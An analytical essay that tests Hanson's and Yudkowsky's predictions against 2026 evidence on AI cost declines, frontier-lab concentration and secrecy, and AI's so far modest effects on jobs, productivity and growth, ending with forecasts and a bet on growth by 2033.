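If rivals catch up quickly, no company can charge a high price for the same ability for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer who waits four months would pay less than half as much for the same performance (13^(1/3) ≈ 2.4).

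How fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls depends heavily on the test. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly fall that range from about 3-fold, on a difficult mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold.

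Falling prices suggest competition, since a company without competitors would have less reason to pass on its savings. They don't prove that developers share their methods, because a single company with steadily better technology could also cut its costs. Older abilities also spread far beyond the large companies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open-weight models that run on a home computer's graphics card reach the level of the best models within about a year. It concludes that a company can hardly hold a market advantage unless it keeps building better models or offers better services.

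These figures all measure the price of abilities that are no longer the newest. The newest abilities, which are the ones that matter for a race between developers, can stay expensive.

### Few companies can afford to lead

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so Anthropic's annual computing budget would pay for only about one.

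The largest cloud companies own much of the hardware needed to train leading models, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A new company could copy every published method and still lack the hardware to train a leading model.

Developers that follow the leaders need less computation to reach a similar level. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored only two points higher the previous August, and Epoch AI's estimate for its training, which it calls speculative, is about 11 times as large. Better methods and distillation could both explain the difference. Of the 324 open-weight models that *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked, only 23 improved on every earlier open model, so even among the followers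 a small minority of models accounts for the advances.

The leaders also hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial advantage, including the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The gaps in the tables are all between released models. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it six months after release, the tables show a lead of six months when the real lead is nine.

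Laboratories have become more secretive about methods too. OpenAI published the number of parameters in GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in 2023. Epoch AI can estimate the computing power used to train the leading open-weight models from China, but lists it as unknown for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of its research because publishing it might speed up competitors.

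So far, secrecy has not delayed the leaders' competitors for long. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. According to Epoch AI, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The American agencies say that distillation helped DeepSeek do this, but a method for training reasoning models still became public.

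### Close rivals in a small group

Hanson correctly predicted that AI designs would converge, that improvements would pass between competitors, and that no project would quickly leave the others behind. The first two outcomes are stronger evidence for his view than the third, because Yudkowsky argued against both in some detail. If Hanson's view implied an 80% chance that knowledge would move easily between AI projects by now, and Yudkowsky's implied 20%, the result would favour Hanson by 4 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a large ratio is fair. The lack of a runaway leader is weaker evidence because Yudkowsky expected one project to break away only once AI could do AI research.

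Hanson was less accurate about how many developers would take part. He described a large community of them. Thousands of companies do build products with AI, but only a handful can train a leading model. This is closer to the market for large passenger jets, where Boeing and Airbus have competed for decades without either falling far behind. In such a market, the leading companies can make similar progress while power remains concentrated among them.

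### When a few months would be enough

A lead of a few months matters more when AI is improving faster. At the recent pace measured by METR, a rival four months behind can handle software tasks about half as long as the leader can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the rival stayed four months behind, the leader could handle tasks 16 times as long as the rival could. A takeoff that lasted only weeks could be over before the rival reached the leader's starting point. Hanson's prediction could therefore fail even if the gap in months stayed the same.

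The gap would grow much faster if only the leader sped up. Suppose the leader starts twice as far along as its rival and doubles every month, while the rival still doubles every four months. After a year the leader has grown 4,096-fold and the rival 8-fold, so the leader is about 1,000 times ahead. This could happen if the leader kept its best model for its own research, so that rivals could not buy or distil it.

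METR found a larger speed-up for Anthropic alone than when it included other companies, which is an early hint of a difference between developers. Differences in testing might explain this, and the gaps between released models have widened only slightly. The clearest warning would be if one laboratory's unreleased models pulled further ahead of its rivals' each quarter as AI took over more of its research. Outsiders can't currently check for this because they can measure only released models.

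## How much has AI changed the economy?

AI has so far changed the economy much less than its abilities might suggest. Hundreds of millions of people use it and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, but American output and productivity are growing at about their usual rates, and no large occupation has disappeared. Hanson's prediction that deep learning would have a limited economic effect has therefore held up for the first ten of the twenty years it covers. But the reason he gave for it has not held up, and he was wrong that the boom would end soon.

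### One very large pipe

In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, Hanson compared deep learning to an improvement in pipes. If an invention makes every kind of pipe cheaper, the gain could be as large as all current spending on pipes. If it helps only with the largest pipes, it may produce dramatic demonstrations, but the total gain will probably be small because small pipes do most of the useful work.

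Hanson thought deep learning helped only with very large prediction problems, because it needed a lot of data and skilled staff. He quoted a computer scientist who said that most firms that think they want advanced AI really need linear regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data. Hanson had also heard that managers were pushing employees to use fashionable deep learning on small problems where older methods worked better. He thought the resulting losses might outweigh the gains from a few big successes.

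This fairly described how firms used machine learning in 2016. A retailer that wanted to predict its sales had to collect and clean its own data, then pay someone to build a model. Language models removed most of that work. Their developers solve one enormous problem, predicting text, and customers use the result for small jobs such as drafting a letter or checking a spreadsheet. Paoli (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion* that OpenAI had 500 million weekly users by March 2025 and 3 million paying business users by June.

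### The signs Hanson looked for

Hanson was arguing against people who took Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk as a sign that machines were about to replace those workers. He reasoned that if machines replaced workers on that scale within two decades, they would create value equal to a large fraction of the world economy, and the machines' suppliers would earn a similar fraction of world income. He listed several signs people should see if this were under way.

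| Sign | What had happened by December 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| A vastly larger industry | Revenue has multiplied, but is still a tiny share of world income | Partly |
| Huge new revenue across many uses | People use AI for many purposes, with the clearest gains in programming | Partly |
| Share prices rising far more than in 2016 | The Nasdaq index is about 4.5 times as high, even after the autumn fall | Yes |
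| The loss of driving jobs and of ten more occupations as large | No occupation of that size has gone | No |

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $10 billion in June 2025, almost twice its 2024 level, according to Paoli, and Anthropic's had tripled in five months to $3 billion. If the two companies had kept up the 4.7-fold growth that leading AI companies achieved in 2025, their combined annualised revenue would be about $130 billion by the end of 2026, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Another four years of such growth would bring it to about half of world output. So either their growth will slow sharply within a few years, or the transformation that Hanson doubted will begin.

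Revenue may understate what AI is worth to its users. Hanson assumed that suppliers would collect roughly the value they created, but competition has cut the price of a given level of AI performance so quickly that customers probably keep much of the benefit.

Investment is much larger than revenue. Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Analysts push back on claims AI is driving the economy* (2026). That equals about 2% of American output, though some of the spending is abroad. In Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, the economist Anton Korinek says AI investment has grown 2.5-fold a year for two years, and that this spending would be hard to justify if AI stopped improving. Korinek is not a neutral observer, since he leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic.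 In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) writes that everything America has invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of economic growth.

### Did the boom bust?

Hanson added to his essay that the prospect of a transformation should be raising share prices "far more than we've seen". The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has since more than quadrupled, from about 5,400 in December 2016 to 24,187 on December 4, 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens…*, 2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, was worth less than $60 billion at the end of 2016 and reached $5 trillion in October 2025.

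The Nasdaq figure already includes a sharp fall. On November 5 the index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months…*, 2026). The main index of chip makers fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month…*, 2026). Reuters described investors as worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

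The fall so far is much milder than the dot-com bust, in which the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value, but it may not be over. Even a crash now would come too late to fit Hanson's forecast of an early bust. Since 2016, the boom has lasted ten more years, and hopes that AI will remake the world economy have grown. Anyone who sold AI shares on his advice missed one of the largest rises in stock market history.

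A crash also wouldn't show that AI had no lasting economic effect. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that investors lost heavily on railways in the late nineteenth century and on information technology in the dot-com boom, yet both raised long-run productivity. Hanson's predictions about the boom and about the economy therefore need separate scores.

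### Jobs

About 3% of American workers drive for a living. Hanson thought that even if self-driving vehicles replaced most of them within a few decades, this would be no faster than past automation. He thought another ten occupations as large would have to be automated in the same period to show that this time was different. With driving, these would make up about a third of all jobs, still less than Frey and Osborne's 47%. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but most drivers still have their jobs.

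Any losses so far seem to be concentrated among young people in a few kinds of work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The gap would be the same if, for example, exposed jobs had shrunk by 11% while others grew by 10%, so it doesn't mean that 19% of those jobs disappeared.

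*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations. This may be because employers find it easier to leave a junior post unfilled than to dismiss someone.

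Evidence from Canada suggests that AI may not be the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the decline. Even if AI caused the whole gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, the effect would be far smaller than the loss of ten occupations the size of driving.

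### More code, few more programs

Programming is where AI is most useful, so it offers an early look at what AI might do to other work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is impressive, though developers under such orders can also raise the number of changes by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

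Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A simple model can account for the difference. Suppose that writing code is a share *c* of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30% if 1 − *c* + *c*/2.8 = 1/1.3, so *c* is about 36%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and persuading people to use it. At that share, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%.

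### Growth and productivity

These effects are too small to show up in national statistics. The July 1, 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reported that American output was growing at around its historical average. It found no break from recent levels in labour productivity (output per hour worked) or total factor productivity (the part of output that hours and capital don't explain). "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet," Korinek told Cole.

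Some analysts still see a large effect on GDP. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI giving you dot-com déjà vu?* (2026) reports that AI may have accounted for about 40% of American growth in 2025, which would be 0.8 percentage points of the roughly 2% total. But Tech Newsday reports that some economists think AI's contribution is much smaller.

Imports could explain a lot of the disagreement. Statisticians subtract them from GDP, so if a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $60 billion of that goes on foreign chips, GDP rises by only $40 billion. That $40 billion is spending on building AI, and it would count towards GDP even if nobody used the data centre. Hanson's prediction was about the benefits of using AI, so the productivity figures are a better test of it.

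### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in growth, before it showed up in the growth rate. In one of his simulations, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year while the number of workers stays constant. Growth keeps accelerating even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital slowly becomes a larger share of the economy.

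Computing can take over the economy only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and information technology is above 1. This elasticity measures how readily firms switch from one to the other when prices change. Nordhaus set it at 1.25 in his simulation. At that value, if computing gets 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 12.5% more of it relative to labour, so computing's share of their spending grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would use only about 5% more, and computing's share would shrink.

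Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning. The Stanford lab now tracks three of them, along with other measures.

| Expected before a growth explosion | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Failed or ambiguous | Not tracked: timely estimates are hard to get |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed or ambiguous | No change from recent levels |
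| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Failed or ambiguous | Not tracked: the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Passed, slowly | Mild evidence for computing equipment |
| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | Failed or ambiguous | Not tracked: regular estimates are hard to find |

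The two shares that passed were rising very slowly, so Nordhaus put a growth explosion a century or more away. Hanson counted the other four tests as rejected in his summary, which is slightly stronger than Nordhaus's own conclusion.

Stanford's full list has twelve indicators. In July 2026 the lab classed two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence" overall. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates what might have happened if that trend had stopped in 2010. A result in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an indicator can qualify just by continuing to rise as it did before ChatGPT, as both strong indicators did. Capital's growing share of income is consistent with Nordhaus's model, but there is no sign yet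 that AI has made that share grow faster.

AI itself seems to meet the condition on spending. Its price has been falling very quickly, yet investment in it has more than doubled each year. An elasticity above 1 would produce this pattern, but spending on a successful new product always rises at first, as people discover uses for it. A better test will come once most firms that want AI have it. If they then spend a growing share of their budgets on it as it gets cheaper, Nordhaus's reasons for expecting a long wait will look much weaker.

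### Why powerful AI can add little to output

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks weak links explain why AI can be so capable and yet have so little effect on growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, summer 2026), he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as a computer did in the 1970s. Economists who use one are not 100 million times as productive, because although it can solve their equations instantly, they still have to decide which equations to solve.

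Suppose ten people in a workshop make bicycle frames and ten make wheels. If machines start making the wheels for nothing, the wheel-makers can switch to frames, and the workshop will produce twice as many bicycles. It can't produce more than that, however good the machines become, because people still make every frame. If the wheel-makers can't learn to make frames, output won't rise at all. Similarly, if half of all tasks in an economy become free but must be combined in fixed proportion with the rest, output at most doubles.

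Jones uses a less rigid version, in which a lot of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. He sets the elasticity of substitution at one half in the article, which 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*. At that value, if tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). For other elasticities *σ* below 1, the factor is (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*).

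| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output if *σ* = 0.2 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% higher | 2% higher | 4% higher |
| 50% | 19% higher | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 78% higher | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so Jones calculates that infinite free software would make Americans only 2% richer. In another of his illustrations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all mental work, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2, at which weak links limit output much more than in his doubling example. The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity, and nobody knows the right value for tasks that AI has only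 begun to do.

Weak links limit the size of a gain but don't determine how fast it arrives. Doubling output over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, and doubling it over ten years would add about 7. Either would be extraordinary for a rich country. To predict only modest growth, economists also have to argue that automation will be slow or that weak links constrain output very tightly.

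Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to try to measure the effects of automating new tasks and of improving machines at tasks they already did. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit thus came from automating new tasks. One of their main inputs is shaky, though, because they estimated which tasks firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

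In simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060, so the model stops being useful some time before then. In both cases, most of the acceleration comes late, when machines take over the last weak links.

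The same reasoning explains why some exposed occupations are doing well. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay. Radiologists also do other work, which becomes more valuable when reading scans gets cheaper. He expects Uber drivers to fare worse, because a self-driving car does their whole job.

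Hanson's own explanation for slow job losses was that jobs might differ by many orders of magnitude in how good a machine must be to take them over. For example, jobs might be spread evenly over twenty levels, each requiring a machine ten times as good as the last. Machines that got ten times better every five years would then take over only 5% of jobs in each five-year period, even though they were improving exponentially.

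If AI systems get ten times better every year, they will take over 5% of jobs a year, and all of them within twenty years. Jones's article cites an Epoch AI estimate that the effective computing power used to train AI, which counts better methods as well as more chips, has been growing about tenfold a year. This estimate measures inputs to AI and may overstate how much better AI gets at jobs. Still, Hanson's expectation of slow job losses assumed the same steady pace of progress as his century estimate, and that pace has not continued.

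### Adoption takes time

People may go on doing tasks for years after AI can do them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, which all happen at different speeds. A laboratory may improve a language model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it also needs suitable software, new procedures and staff who trust the results. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades.

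Electricity followed this pattern. Steam-powered factories had to reorganise production before they could benefit much from small electric motors, and some had to move. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

AI can spread faster than electricity did because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. But using a chatbot to write emails saves a worker a few minutes. Most of the gain from electricity came after owners redesigned their factories, and firms have only begun to redesign their work around AI. AI agents might speed up that redesign, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how long it will take.

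### How high could growth go?

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Anthropic has published three scenarios, with annual growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%. Unemployment is 12% in the last scenario, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026).

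Ben Moll and Alex Imas are economists who expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively and still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. An answer of "twice as rich" implies growth of 4.7% a year, and growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and list five conditions that double-digit growth would require:

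- firms automate quickly across the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on scarce land or human company;
- someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to make it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain;
- AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively.

A long list of requirements is less decisive than it looks. If each of the five conditions had an independent 50% chance, all five would hold only 3% of the time, but at 80% each, the figure would be 33%. The conditions may also share causes, which would raise the chance of all five holding. For example, an AI that could automate research could probably automate a lot of other work.

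The second condition resembles a complaint from the Bennett School of Public Policy that economists study how AI could raise productivity but seldom ask what people would want the extra output for. If machines lower the price of things people already have enough of, people will spend the savings elsewhere, perhaps on services that still need human workers.

People who expect faster growth mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers this the main reason they disagree with economists who expect slower growth. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation may come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for. Growth by then is 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Korinek told Cole that if AI research became fully automated,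 a growth explosion could follow in as little as three years.

Jones believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. After he finished his article, Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has worked there since June 30, 2026, on leave from Stanford.

### Do small effects favour the economists?

AI's small effects on the economy so far don't favour Hanson over Yudkowsky. Neither man's view in 2008 implied that growth would rise before machines could replace most workers, so ordinary growth in 2026 was about equally likely under both.

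The evidence counts against people who thought deep learning would transform the economy soon. To use invented figures, suppose that in 2016 they gave a 40% chance of a clear rise in productivity growth by 2026, while Hanson and Nordhaus gave it 5%. The absence of a rise then favours the economists by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. That modest ratio seems right, since even enthusiasts could have expected a delay. The evidence counts less against Frey and Osborne than people often suppose, because they estimated how many jobs could be automated and did not forecast how many people would lose them.

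The period just before human-level AI should be more informative. If the economists are right about weak links and adoption, growth should rise gradually, perhaps to 4 or 5% a year, as AI takes over more work while people still do many tasks. If growth instead stays near 2% until one project's AI can do almost everything, and growth then jumps, Yudkowsky will have been right. A jump shared among many firms would favour Hanson.

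### Betting on 2033

Debate has done little to settle how fast the economy will grow. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament that brought together 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The experts' median was 25% and the superforecasters' was 5%. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' was still 25%.

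In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, until they could summarise them to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either. The writer, who is one of the sceptics, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, and that people's forecasts therefore depend mostly on the beliefs they started with.

Bayes' rule shows why this could happen. If a new argument favours explosive growth by 2 to 1, someone who gave it a 2.5% chance should move to about 5%, and someone who gave it 25% should move to 40%. Both have responded correctly, but they still disagree widely. Moving the first person to 25% would take evidence that favours explosive growth by 13 to 1, and no economic model or historical comparison is that convincing.

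In August 2026 five people made a bet on American economic growth, with the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak must be at least a year old, so an ordinary recovery from a recession won't count. The bet counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics begin to include AI systems.

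MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these 4-to-1 odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%, and worth opposing for anyone who puts it lower. MacAskill's side could therefore have made a sensible bet even if they thought they would probably lose.

A win for Moll's side would also change the argument less than a loss. Suppose believers give such growth a 25% chance by 2033 and sceptics give it 2%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the sceptics by 98 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1, but if it does, the evidence favours the believers by 12.5 to 1. Moll's side would win whether growth was 2% or 5% a year, although 5% would be the fastest sustained growth most Americans can remember.
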